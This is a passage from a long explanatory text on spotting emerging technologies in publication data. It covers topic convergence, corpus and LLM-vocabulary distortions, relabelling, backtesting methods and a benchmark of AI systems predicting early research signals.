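Some of the 221 entries were famous by 2024, including large language models, mRNA vaccines, the metaverse and non-fungible tokens, because activeness measures how recent the papers are, not how little known the technology is. The list also includes grey hydrogen, the conventional kind, which industry has made from natural gas for decades. Its colour name is recent, so it seems to be the kind of false positive that the manual check is meant to catch. Other entries, such as biphenylene networks and osmotic energy harvesting, are much closer to what a policymaker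 would want from such a list.

### Convergence between topics

A technology can also emerge when two existing ones combine, and the count for either one alone may not show this. Mühlroth and Grottke, in *Artificial Intelligence in Innovation*, cite patent research that treats the first time two previously unrelated technology classes appear together in a patent as a sign of innovation. Such combinations are more frequent when patents in the two classes already cite each other, so these citations may give some warning before the first joint patent.

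Sternfeld and colleagues look for convergence in text. For each period, they take the set of triples that mention topic *A* and the set that mention topic *B*, and calculate the Jaccard similarity:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The similarity between two topics is the number of triples that belong to both divided by the number that belong to at least one. Suppose retrieval augmentation has 100 triples, conversational agents have 400, and 20 belong to both. The similarity is 20/480, or 4.2%. If those numbers later rise to 300, 600 and 100, the similarity rises to 100/800, or 12.5%, and the topics appear to be converging.

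The measure can mislead when one topic is much larger than the other. If a new topic has 30 triples and all of them also belong to an established topic with 3,000, *J* is 1%. If the new topic grows to 300 triples, all still shared with the established one, *J* rises to 10%. The rise reflects the new topic's growth, not convergence, because the established topic contained all of its triples both times. Dividing the number of shared triples by the number in the smaller topic would give 100% in both cases. A scanner could use that figure for convergence and measure growth separately.

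DRIFT offers a different measure, acceleration, which is the change in the cosine similarity of two words' vectors from one period to the next. In abstracts on computational linguistics, "translation" and "attention" moved closer together between 2015 and 2021, when attention mechanisms became standard in machine translation. But as with grouping by embeddings, rival technologies can have similar vectors, so they may seem to converge even if no one is combining them.

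### Conference seasons

Paper counts on arXiv also follow the academic calendar. Sternfeld and colleagues found peaks around May and June and again in October, when researchers post papers for two large language-processing conferences. A scanner who compared April with June could mistake a deadline for a trend. The team therefore splits each topic's monthly count into three parts:

papers = trend + seasonal component + residual

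It estimates the trend with a moving average. A 12-month average centred on each month needs about six months of later data, so the trend is least certain for the most recent months, which interest horizon scanners most.

The paper describes this correction for the number of papers but does not say whether the team also applied it to the Jaccard series. The omission may not matter much, because the ratio doesn't change if a conference raises the overlap and both topics by the same proportion.

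### What the convergence analysis flagged

After seasonal correction, most topics related to language models surged in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Conversational AI and language understanding grew the most, while deep learning and reinforcement learning changed little. The "conversational AI" topic is also loosely grouped, since its most frequent key terms include "generative adversarial", a term for a technique best known for producing images.

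Sternfeld and colleagues also drew a network of topics and coloured a link red if more than 70% of its triples dated from 2022 to 2024. This is the JRC's activeness measure applied to a seven-year period. A link with the same number of triples every year would score 43%, and that number would need to grow by about 40% a year for the link to turn red. The emerging links included one between instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) and natural language. The link between language understanding and fact checking was declining.

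The team then plotted the ten pairs of topics whose Jaccard similarity had risen most between 2018 and 2024. Several pairs' similarities rose quickly after ChatGPT's release and began to fall in 2024. The overlap between retrieval augmentation and conversational agents was stronger and had not levelled off. The team used this result and the network to identify these two as emerging transformative technologies as of the end of 2024. They also picked out on-device speech recognition and language models for writing code from the patent applications.

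The drop in several overlaps is a warning, because someone who stopped scanning at the end of 2023 would probably have flagged those pairs too. The chart can't show how common such false alarms are, because the team chose pairs for their rise up to 2024, which excludes any pair that rose in 2023 and then fell all the way back.

The flags also came late. Patrick Lewis and colleagues had introduced retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, and ChatGPT, a conversational agent, had been famous for two years by the end of 2024. The paper leaves validation and longer-term prediction to future research.

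Growth after 2022 was almost certain because the team chose its field and search terms after language models had succeeded. The key terms come only from abstracts that mention "large language model" or "LLM". Most of these abstracts date from after ChatGPT's release, so the terms reflect the vocabulary of 2023 and 2024, and topics built from them will tend to show a surge in those years.

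## Changes in the corpus that look like new technology

A term's count can rise even when no more researchers are working on the technology. The archive may have grown, or authors may have changed how they write, started writing more papers each, or given old work a fashionable name. Any of these can raise growth measures just as a new technology would, so analysts have to check for them separately.

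### A growing archive

From January to October 2026, arXiv received 156,364 papers with a main category in computer science, 36.5% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Chen and colleagues. A term that appeared in 1% of these papers in both years would have risen from 1,145 papers to 1,564, even though researchers were no more interested in it. The distortion was larger in October, when submissions were 47.4% higher than a year earlier.

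Language models may not explain all of the recent growth in submissions. Chen and colleagues estimate that submissions grew by 9.5% a year from 2020 to 2022 and by 25.2% a year from 2023 to 2025, but 2020 to 2022 was a slow period. With data going back to 2010, the estimates are 22.7% a year before 2023 and 29.5% since. The team does not present either comparison as an effect of AI.

The usual correction is to use the term's share of all papers. Chen and colleagues compare topics this way across two six-month periods, October 2025 to March 2026 and May to October 2026. Their collection of papers in AI and related categories has 58,645 from the first period and 78,585 from the second, so a topic needed 34% more papers to keep its share.

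The two periods cover different months, however, and the second contains more of the conference season. Comparing the same months of successive years would avoid this.

Shares can also mislead when some fields grow faster than others. Suppose a term appears in 2% of computing papers and 0.2% of all other papers, and neither figure changes:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing papers | 50,000 | 100,000 |
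| Other papers | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Papers with the term | 1,100 | 2,100 |
| Share of all papers | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Share with fixed field weights | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The count nearly doubles and the share rises by 27% only because computing has become a larger part of the corpus. For a term typical of the other fields, the share would fall from 1.1% to 0.8%, which could hide a slow-growing technology.

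The last row of the table corrects for this by giving each field the same weight in every period:

adjusted share = ∑ *w*_c × *s*_c

Here *s*_c is the term's share of the papers in field *c* in that period, and *w*_c is the field's share of the corpus in a chosen base year. In the example, both weights are 50%, so the adjusted share is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 0.2% = 1.1% in each year. Chen and colleagues hold the mix of categories fixed in this way when they compare phrases in abstracts from late 2025 and autumn 2026.

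Fixed weights can also remove real growth. If 80% of the papers in a small category concern one technology, the category may double because of that technology while the technology's share of its papers stays at 80%. A scanner should look at the growth of each field alongside the adjusted shares. The weights also correct only for shifts between the fields they use, so a fast-growing specialism within a broad category can still distort the shares on a smaller scale.

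### Words that language models prefer

Many authors now use LLMs to translate or polish their papers, and these models favour certain words. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, tracked 80 such terms in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. The table gives the percentage of abstracts that contain some of them:

| Term | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
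|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| enhance | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| crucial | 3.3 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| underscore | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| intricate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| thus | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

Use of the word "underscore" rose 31.5-fold (before rounding) in four years, or about 137% a year. Blockchain, the fastest-growing topic in Javier and colleagues' study, grew 106% a year. The trend for "intricate" looks more like that of a failed technology, since its use rose steeply up to 2024 and fell by half in 2025.

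Of the 80 terms, 45 became less common in abstracts in 2025. Thelwall and Kousha suggest that authors may be avoiding the best-known signs of AI use, or that newer models use different words. A list of words to ignore therefore needs regular updating.

Extracting only nouns removes most of these words, since they are mainly verbs and adjectives. But adjectives remain in noun phrases such as "robust framework", and some keyphrase extractors keep verbs, as KeyBERT does in "enhance code retrieval".

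Field entropy helps less than one might expect because fields have taken up LLMs at different speeds. Words like "enhance" occur in every field, so they should have high entropy, but their use has grown unevenly. Across the 80 terms, the share of abstracts containing a term rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points in the journals *Information* and *Sustainability* and 0.2 in *Insects* and *Cancers*. If a word starts in 1% of the abstracts in each of two fields and rises to 8% in one and 2% in the other, its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.50, and it looks more like a specialist term.

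The rise of a word does not prove that LLMs caused it. Thelwall and Kousha estimate the chance that an LLM was responsible for a term in a 2025 article as

(*p*₂₀₂₅ − *p*₂₀₂₁) / *p*₂₀₂₅

where *p* is the share of articles containing the term. For "enhance" in abstracts this gives 74%. It would give 100% for the name of any material discovered after 2021, because the formula attributes the whole increase to LLMs. The team acknowledges that new topics and changes in who publishes can also raise a term's frequency.

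### Excess vocabulary

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method from studies of the Covid pandemic, which estimated excess deaths by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They did the same for words in 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For a word in year *Y*, the expected frequency is

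*q* = *p*(*Y* − 2) + 2 × max[*p*(*Y* − 2) − *p*(*Y* − 3), 0]

This extends the word's earlier growth by two years, or keeps its frequency level if it was falling. The projection for 2024 uses only 2021 and 2022, because LLMs could already have affected the abstracts of 2023. The method then compares the actual frequency *p* with *q* in two ways:

gap = *p* − *q* and ratio = *p* / *q*

In the MDPI abstracts, for example, "crucial" rose from 3.3% to 3.5% between 2021 and 2022, so its expected frequency in 2024 is 3.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.9%. Its actual frequency was 9.9%, a gap of 6 percentage points and a ratio of 2.5. The gap is more useful for finding common words, and the ratio for finding rare ones.

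In PubMed abstracts, "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected in 2024. "Ebola" appeared 9.9 times as often as expected in 2015 and "zika" 40.4 times in 2017, while some Covid-related words exceeded 1,000 times during the pandemic. This comparison of observed and expected frequencies found 190 excess words in 2021 and 454 in 2024. It detects any sudden change in what scientists write, whether the cause is a virus, a writing tool or a technology. One of the excess words was "convolutional", which describes a type of neural network common in image analysis.

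To separate these causes, Kobak and colleagues sorted all 900 excess words by hand into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "notably", without seeing which year each word came from. Almost all the excess words from the pandemic were content words, while almost all those from 2024 were style words. Nouns made up 79% of the content words. Of the 379 style words from 2024, 66% were verbs and 14% were adjectives.

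Horizon scanners could do the same, since a few hundred words a year are manageable to read. They would still have to separate content words about technologies from those about epidemics. The method also picks up weak signals late, because it considers only words found in more than one in 10,000 abstracts for two years running, which in PubMed means over 100 abstracts a year.

Publishers can create excess words too. Many PubMed abstracts include extra text, such as a copyright line or instructions for citing the article, which a journal may start adding in a particular year. The team removed such text from 286,744 abstracts and deleted 3,514 correction and retraction notices.

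A single journal can have the same effect with genuine abstracts. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024), the study's preprint, cites "mitogenome", an excess word in 2016 that appeared mostly in the journal *Mitochondrial DNA*. A scanner can catch such cases by recalculating a term's growth without the journal that contributes most to it.

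### How much of the literature has changed

Each gap also gives a minimum estimate of LLM use. If a style word appears in 5 percentage points more abstracts than expected, LLMs probably affected at least 5% of abstracts. By combining many style words, Kobak and colleagues estimated that authors used LLMs for at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

The true figure is probably much higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point out that some abstracts written with an LLM would have contained the word anyway. If *β* is the share of texts written with an LLM's help, the observed frequency *q* of a word is a mixture:

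*q* = (1 − *β*) *p*_human + *β* *p*_LLM

Nobody knows *p*_LLM, the word's frequency in texts written with an LLM, but it cannot exceed 1. Therefore

*β* ≥ (*q* − *p*_human) / (1 − *p*_human)

In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in the collection, compared with an expected 33%. The simple gap is 17 percentage points, while the new formula gives 0.17/0.67, or at least 25%.

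Using larger sets of words and a dataset of 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from that month show signs of LLM use. In simulations, the method came within two percentage points of the true share. On real papers, its accuracy also depends on using writing from 2018–2022 to project how people would write later, and this projection becomes less reliable every year. People may pick up words from LLMs or deliberately avoid those words.

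Given these figures, a scanner who compares 2022 with 2025 is mostly comparing human writing with LLM-assisted writing. Thelwall and Kousha suggest that LLMs may favour standard English over specialist wording, which could make some technical terms seem to decline.

One check is to look for the term in methods sections. Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length and found signs of LLM use in 67% of abstracts but only 32% of methods sections. If researchers are using a technology, the term for it should become more common in both.

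Another check is to compare countries. In 2025, an estimated 28% of papers from the United Kingdom and 85% from South Korea were written with LLM help. If a term has become more common only in countries where "underscore" and "crucial" have too, the rise may reflect LLM writing style. This evidence is weaker for technologies such as batteries, because some countries specialise in them.

### Papers written largely by AI

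Signs of LLM use in a paper don't show how much of it the model wrote, and most of these papers may have been only lightly edited by an LLM. But AI systems can now propose hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results, and Chen and colleagues expect such systems to add papers of uneven quality. This makes the number of papers on a subject a weaker measure of how much attention researchers give it.

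Suppose 100 researchers work on a topic and each writes two papers a year. If AI tools let them each write three, the topic's annual count rises from 200 to 300 with no new researchers. Dividing by the total number of papers corrects for this only if output grows at the same rate in every topic. That is unlikely, because an AI system can run a software experiment from start to finish but cannot build a fusion reactor, so topics that need only a computer will tend to make up a growing share of papers.

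Counting distinct authors or teams is the natural check, because that count doesn't rise when the same researchers write more papers. A scanner can also look for bursts, which Chen and colleagues define as several papers by one first author within 30 days that share a coauthor and have similar titles and abstracts. They found 2,831 such papers among 176,220. In 2026, papers in bursts were about half as likely as others from the same month to reach the top tenth for early citations. A burst may have nothing to do with AI, but counting it as one paper stops a single productive author from creating a trend. This correction matters mainly for terms with few papers, since bursts make up only 1.6% of the total.

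arXiv has responded to the flood of papers by changing what it accepts. In October 2025 its computer-science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. It explained that LLMs had made such papers quick and easy to write. In January 2026 arXiv also stopped letting first-time authors qualify with an institutional email address alone. They also needed to be an author of an earlier arXiv paper, or else to get an endorsement from an established author in the field.

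Submissions in computer science still rose by 36.5%, so the number of ordinary research papers may have grown even faster. The new rules can make interest in a technology appear to fall. If 60 research papers and 30 reviews mention it each year, and the reviews disappear, its count falls by a third with no change in the research. Reviews that pass peer review may return months later, making interest appear to recover. The endorsement rule may also make it harder for people outside established research groups to get their first paper onto arXiv, which could delay early signs of the technologies they work on.

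To check for this, a scanner can mark the dates of rule changes on every chart and see whether many unrelated terms jump or drop at the same time. Excluding reviews and position papers from the whole period makes the years before and after October 2025 more comparable. A second source with different rules, such as Scopus, can help confirm a trend.

### Old work under a new name

Authors also have reasons to describe existing work in fashionable terms, since a popular name can attract readers and funding. With invented counts:

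| Name | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| multi-agent system | 900 | 700 | 400 |
| agentic AI | 0 | 200 | 500 |
| Either name | 900 | 900 | 900 |

"Agentic AI" appears to be growing rapidly, but the total number of papers on the subject does not change. Fixed field weights and author counts would not reveal this, because the authors are real and work in the same field as before. The JRC finds such cases by rewriting its search queries.

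Grouping the two names as one term would solve the problem if the link between them were known. To find the older name, one can search for terms that are declining in the same field, then check whether the authors who adopted the new name had used any of them. One can also delete the new name from the abstracts and search for the most similar papers from before the name existed. If those papers describe the same methods and problems, probably only the name is new. Someone should read a sample of the matches to confirm this.

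None of these tests is conclusive. Researchers who move to a new technology often come from the one it replaces, so a real transition can also show an old name declining and the same authors publishing under the new one. The papers' content is better evidence than their authorship. In the example, a scanner would check whether the "agentic" papers use language models to plan and act, which the older multi-agent systems did not.

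A milder form of relabelling is to mention a fashionable technology in a paper about something else. Chen and colleagues give three examples of abstracts that matched their search for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). One paper proposed a new RAG method, another mentioned retrieval only as an existing approach, and the third used RAG in a chat interface about an indigenous community's worldview. Each paper adds one to the term's document frequency.

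The team also had a language model judge whether a sample of abstracts were about the topic they matched, and required it to quote supporting text. It judged 74% of the papers that matched in the title to be on topic, but only 59% of those that matched in the abstract alone. For AI self-improvement, the figure for abstract-only matches was 29%.

A scanner can therefore count title matches separately, or have a language model label each mention as the subject of the paper, a tool or background. If only background mentions are growing, more papers are naming the technology but no more are studying or using it. Growth in mentions as a tool is more encouraging, because it suggests that people outside the original community have found the technology useful.

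## Backtests against later publications and citations

Researchers evaluate a method with backtests, applying it to data up to a past date and comparing the terms it flags with what happened later. Later papers and citations are the easiest outcomes to check because they are in the same databases as the abstracts. They show whether a topic grew or attracted attention, but not whether anyone built anything useful with it.

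### What a fair backtest needs

In a fair backtest, no document from after the cut-off date may influence any step, from the choice of terms to the dictionary of abbreviations. Even a download limited to old papers can include records added after the cut-off, because databases keep adding papers from past years. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, first collected the Scopus papers from 2012 in 2013. By 2018 their collection for 2012 had grown to 2.42 million papers, about 10% of which were missing from the first collection.

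The analyst should also define success before seeing any results. For example, a term might count as a success if it appears in at least 50 papers in the three years after the cut-off and at least twice as many as in the three years before. Otherwise the analyst may be tempted to choose whichever definition makes the flags look best.

Finally, a backtest should compare the method with a simple baseline, such as assuming that last year's growth rate continues. Under this rule, a term that went from 20 papers to 30 would go to 45. If about 40% of the rule's flags are correct, an elaborate method that also gets about 40% right is no improvement.

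### Why most flags are wrong even when a method works

Technologies that matter are rare, and this limits the precision of even a good method. Suppose 50 of 10,000 terms will matter, and a method flags 60% of those 50 and only 2% of the rest:

| | Will matter | Will not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 199 | 229 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,751 | 9,771 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

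Only 30 of the 229 flags are right, which is a precision of 13%. In general, if *b* is the base rate (the share of terms that will matter), *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of the other terms that the method wrongly flags, then

precision = *rb* / [*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

A precision of 13% is still 26 times better than picking terms at random, and analysts could read about 229 terms in a few weeks. But if 500 terms went on to matter instead of 50, the same method would have a precision of 61%. A backtest in which many terms succeed therefore makes a method look much better than it would in a real scan.

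### The synthetic-biology contest

In *Contest* (Porter, Youtie and colleagues, 2018), the developers of the emergence score invited others to beat it. Each team would get ten years of abstracts from synthetic biology, which redesigns organisms for new purposes, and predict which topics would be especially prominent in the next two years. Thirteen teams took part and used at least 19 methods, according to *Measuring tech emergence* (Porter, Chiavetta and Newman, 2020). Some analysed citations and networks of researchers as well as text.

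VPInstitute's *Measuring Tech Emergence CONTEST* called for a ranked list of about ten terms. For each term, the judges would divide the number of records in the two years after the data ended by the number in the last two years of the data. They wanted both high ratios and substantial counts, since a term that goes from two records to 12 has a ratio of six but may still be of no interest. They had no exact formula for combining the two, and they also considered how compelling they found the terms.

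This contest was closer to a fair backtest than most published evaluations, because the organisers withheld the later records and the search query and gave the teams only nine days to respond. However, the teams received the data in April 2019 and the organisers announced the winners in June, so the two "future" years had already passed. The test therefore relied on the teams not looking up the later papers.

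A team from Wuhan University won, and one from Beijing University of Technology came second. VPInstitute's *Measuring Tech Emergence*, which announced the result, reports that several entrants did rather well but gives no scores. The final decision also depended on how useful the terms were and how good each team's model was. That is reasonable for a prize but makes the ranking harder to interpret as a measure of accuracy.

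Ten terms are also too few to separate skill from luck. Suppose all 13 teams were equally good, and each of their terms had an even chance of being a high-growth term. There would still be a 52% chance that at least one team got eight or more of its ten terms right.

### Three methods on LEDs and flash memory

Ranaei and colleagues compared term counts, the emergence score and a topic model (LDA) on 65,222 records about LEDs and 10,968 about flash memory. They used all the records up to 2016 and held out no years. They judged the results against a table of concepts they expected to find, which they drew up from their own reading of recent publications.

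The count-based method ranked words by the change in their frequency from one year to the next. With plain counts, the top words for flash memory were general ones such as "memory" and "voltage". The useful results came from TF-IDF weighting, which favors words found in few documents and brought up specific materials, such as the compound TCNQ in 2006–2007. But the top terms changed so much from year to year that the team questioned the method's stability.

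The emergence score ranked "solid state drive" first, although solid state drives were already a commercial product. It also identified two newer types of memory. The topic model sorted the LED papers into just eight topics and showed a shift towards organic LEDs.

Ranaei and colleagues deliberately did not say which method was best, and their design could not have determined it. They looked for technologies they already knew about and did not count the flagged terms that failed to become emerging technologies, so nobody can calculate precision from the results. The comparison is more useful for showing what kind of output each method gives.

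### Exceptional growth in 100,000 research clusters

Klavans and colleagues ran a much larger test. They used citations to sort tens of millions of Scopus papers into about 100,000 clusters, so each cluster represents a narrow research problem. This avoids the problem of competing names for the same technology, but the results show only how predictable the growth of these clusters is. A method that tracks terms might do better or worse.

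A cluster counts as a success if its share of all papers grows by more than 8% a year up to a target date three years ahead. The team measures this growth from the cluster's best year so far:

annual growth = (share in target year / share in peak year)^(1 / years between them) − 1

Measuring growth from a cluster's earlier peak prevents a recovery from looking like new growth. One cluster that dipped and recovered grew 14.8% a year from the forecast date, but only 6.3% a year from its earlier peak.

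The team tried ten indicators and kept four:

score = 0.292 × stage + 0.473 × paper vitality + 0.100 × change in reference vitality + 0.113 × top-journal papers

Stage is highest when the cluster is at its peak. Paper vitality is high when most of the cluster's papers are recent. The third indicator rises when authors start citing newer work than before, and the fourth counts papers in 250 leading journals. All four indicators are on a standard scale, so their weights are comparable.

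The benchmark comes from IARPA's FUSE programme, which ran until 2017 and struggled to find a good measure of success, partly because small changes in small counts swamped the growth rates. It settled on one from weather forecasting, the critical success index:

CSI = correct flags / (correct flags + false flags + missed successes)

FUSE set its threshold at a CSI of 25%, the score of forecasters who warn of a major storm three days ahead. Their warnings are right about a third of the time, and they miss about half of all storms. For every 50 storms they predict correctly, they raise 100 false alarms and miss 50 storms, which gives a CSI of 50/200.

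The main results are for forecasts from 2014, checked in 2017, for clusters with at least 20 papers a year. The table gives six of the nine fields:

| Field | Clusters that succeeded | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 5.7% | 45.9% | 68.3% |
| Computing | 5.3% | 42.9% | 64.5% |
| Biochemistry | 3.6% | 42.1% | 62.2% |
| Medicine | 2.1% | 35.4% | 51.3% |
| Sustainability | 3.7% | 30.7% | 45.5% |
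| Civics (politics, law, economics) | 3.5% | 19.7% | 29.7% |

Six of the nine fields met the benchmark, a good result given the low base rates. In medicine, a flagged cluster was 17 times as likely to succeed as one chosen at random.

Recall is about one and a half times precision in every row because the team set the number of flags at one and a half times the number of clusters that succeeded. Nobody could have known in 2014 how many clusters would succeed, although the success rate was steady enough from year to year to estimate the number. The team also fitted the four weights to the outcomes of forecasts from 2013 and 2014, which include the forecasts in the table. This probably inflates the results very little, since there are only four weights and more than 160,000 observations, but it means the 2014 test was not fully out of sample.

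Klavans and colleagues do not compare their score with a simple rule, but their data allow the comparison. In 2013, a rule that flagged every cluster of at least 20 papers that was at its peak would have found 82% of the successes with a precision of 18%, for a CSI of 17%. The full score in 2014 has a CSI of about 27% across the nine fields combined. The extra indicators help, but much of the predictive power comes from knowing that a topic is still growing.

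The team had initially excluded clusters with fewer than 20 papers, partly because users did not care about topics that small. When the team included them, the CSI stayed below 25% in every year tested. This result matters most to horizon scanners because weak signals are small by definition. The method works best once a topic is past the stage they most want to catch.

The top ten forecasts in computing show this too. Eight succeeded, including software-defined networks and the internet of things, but many people already knew about both in 2014. The other two, on monitoring household appliances and saving energy in mobile networks, fell well short of the threshold.

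The team also published forecasts from 2018 before their outcomes were known. The top ten in AI included generative adversarial networks, image captioning and few-shot learning. None of the ten labels mentioned transformers, which dated from 2017 and later became the basis of large language models. Early transformer papers may have been in a listed cluster, such as word embedding, in which case the forecast would have identified the right area without naming the technology. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* describes a newer classifier that predicts which clusters will meet the same definition of growth within three years.

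### Forecasting links between concepts

Another approach is to predict which concepts researchers will combine. Maillart, Chataing and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics*, build a network for each year from OpenAlex. Two concepts are linked if enough papers that year are about both. A model then uses the shape of the network to predict which links will exist one to five years later. One of its most useful clues is the Adamic–Adar index:

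AA(*u*, *v*) = ∑ 1 / ln(number of neighbours of *w*)

The sum runs over every concept *w* linked to both *u* and *v*. A shared neighbour with few other links adds more to the total because it is a more specific connection.

The team tested this on quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and neural implants. To compare the four fields, they trained the model on earlier years and checked it on links in 2022 and 2023. They report the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen pair that is later linked higher than a randomly chosen pair that isn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.954 to 0.967 and were about as good at five years as at one.

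Even a method with an AUC this high can produce mostly false flags when few terms matter, because AUC does not account for the base rate. In the earlier example, 50 of 10,000 terms will matter. If the scores of the important and unimportant terms follow normal curves of equal width, a method with an AUC of 0.96 that finds 60% of the important terms would wrongly flag about 1.3% of the others. Its precision would be 19%.

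The test also mixes old links with new ones. At five years, the strongest predictor was whether the two concepts already had a link. A rule that only predicts that existing links will continue might therefore also have a high AUC, but Maillart and colleagues do not report its AUC. Someone scanning for emerging technologies would want to see the results for new links alone.

Maillart and colleagues compare their AUC with about 0.90 for earlier models, including Gu and Krenn's. However, the networks are different, and Gu and Krenn mainly predicted citations. Maillart and colleagues forecast links instead, and leave it to later work to check whether those links lead to influential papers.

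A second model predicts how many papers a linked pair will have. Its typical error is 57% after one year and 82% after five. Yet more than 85% of the two models' combined one-year forecasts are within 10% of the true value, probably because most pairs never occur together, so a forecast of zero is usually exactly right.

The team also found that their forecasts fitted the experts' expectations in a 2026 book on quantum technologies. Such agreement is weak evidence, since the model and the experts may both be extrapolating the same trend. One predicted link joined quantum technologies to "Generative Grammar", a theory in linguistics, perhaps because OpenAlex had applied that label to papers on generative AI.

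The method is limited as an early-warning system because it uses OpenAlex's fixed list of concepts and cannot forecast a technology that is not on the list. Links also need a minimum number of papers, which reached seven a year by 2023.

### Experts reading trend tables

Würsch and colleagues tested whether their noun extractor could have anticipated the rise of large language models. For each half-year from 2017 to 2021, it tabulated the five nouns closest to each of several keywords. A noun next to the keyword earned 1 point, the next noun 0.5 and the one after that 0.3. Experts then compared the tables with what they knew of the field's history.

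Text mining detected some real developments. In 2019, the nouns near "neural language model" related to conversation research. Later they related to models like BERT, and then to ways of splitting text into units. The term "large language model" emerged in late 2019 and 2020.

Two keywords gave nothing useful. "Fine-tuning" had no associated nouns, and the nouns for "conversational agent" were unrelated to how such agents developed. These gaps are serious because ChatGPT, the product that made language models famous, was a language model fine-tuned for conversation. An analyst who relied on the tables in 2021 would have seen progress in language models but no sign of such a product.

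The successes are also less impressive than they look, because each keyword has 50 nouns (five for each of ten half-years), and someone who knows what happened can easily pick out the ones that fit. The experts had chosen the keywords for their role in the rise of language models, and nobody counted the nouns that matched no later development. A stricter test would remove the dates from the tables and ask the experts to put the periods in order.

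### BackTrend

*BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works backward from established topics. It traces the early signals that preceded them and tests whether AI systems can identify those signals without using later evidence.

The 25 established topics are the AI entries in the 2024 report by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), including large language models, machine unlearning (making a model forget some of its training data) and several kinds of federated learning (training a model on data that stays with its owners). The JRC had published all of them as weak signals, though some were already famous. Zhou's team treats them as mature.

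The team collected 277,700 papers on these topics from 2019 to 2024. A language model extracted up to two research directions from each abstract dated 2019 to 2023, and software merged similar ones, leaving 133,426 candidates. The candidates included problems, such as privacy leakage, and methods, such as sparse attention.

The frequency of a candidate is its share of the topic's papers in a given year, not counting survey articles. For 2024, the team instead counted papers that cite the candidate's early papers, because researchers often rename an idea as it matures. A candidate had to pass four tests:

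| Criterion | Rule |
|---|---|
| Growth | An exponential curve fitted from the starting year to 2023 slopes upwards |
| Later rise | The 2024 frequency is at least 1.2 times the highest from 2019 to 2023 |
| Persistence | For a problem, the 2023 frequency is at least 80% of its highest since the start. For a method, it never falls by more than 20% in a year, except after a year with one paper or none |
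| Early obscurity | Before the starting year, the frequency never exceeds that year's level or 60% of the 2023 level, whichever is higher |

The frequency of retrieval-augmented language models rose every year from 2019 to 2024. Relative to 2023, it was 0.03 in 2019, 0.17 in 2020, 0.25 in 2021, 0.45 in 2022 and 2.95 in 2024.

Only 125 candidates passed, and two of the researchers accepted 66 of them (34 problems and 32 methods). That is about one in 2,000 of the original candidates, a tenth of the base rate in the example of 50 in 10,000. Seven of the 25 topics had no signals.

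Zhou and colleagues then gave seven systems the name of each topic and asked for at least ten early signals from 2019 to 2023. Three were language models working alone, two were language models given 50 relevant papers, and two were research agents that could search for papers. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each answer matched a reference signal. Human judges gave similar scores.

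| System | Type | F1 | Signals found in top ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | model alone | 10.1% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | with papers | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| DR-Tulu-8B | research agent | 6.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | model alone | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | research agent | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | model alone | 5.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | with papers | 4.4% | 12.7% |

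More searching helped only up to a point. The Tongyi agent's top ten answers covered 6.6% of the signals with no searches, 18.2% with up to eight search rounds, and 10.4% with no limit.

### How the systems went wrong

Zhou and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's errors into four types:

- **Topic drift.** For trustworthy AI, the reference signals concerned how far people trust AI. GPT-5.4 listed technical problems such as uncertainty calibration, which is about a model's confidence in its own answers.
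- **Wrong level of detail.** For attention in image-recognition networks, its top answers were small components, while the reference signals were whole families of designs.
- **Near-misses in wording.** For masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words, all 14 answers were variations on the training method. The reference signals included vision-language models, which use the idea elsewhere.
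- **Incomplete coverage.** For machine unlearning, it found the federated version in ninth place but missed unlearning on graphs.

Most of these answers are sensible, and some might have been useful to a scanner. Two people judged a sample of 100 unmatched answers without seeing the reference list. One considered 57% of them plausible early signals, and the other 49%.

### What the BackTrend scores mean

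A perfect F1 was impossible in this test, so a score of 10.1% is less poor than it looks. The 66 signals form 30 lists, one for each topic's problems or methods, with an average of 2.2 signals per list. If a system gives ten different answers and finds both signals on a list of two, its recall is 100% but its precision is 20%, so its F1 is 33%. The share of signals found in the top ten answers is a fairer measure, but the best system still missed more than four-fifths of them.

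The systems also had some unfair advantages. They had information about which topics had matured, which a scanner in 2023 would have lacked. The team removed papers published after 2023 from the search results, but the models had been trained on later text, and a prompt telling them to ignore it is a weak safeguard. On the other hand, the best models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than any of the seven tested, so the scores do not show what AI can do now.

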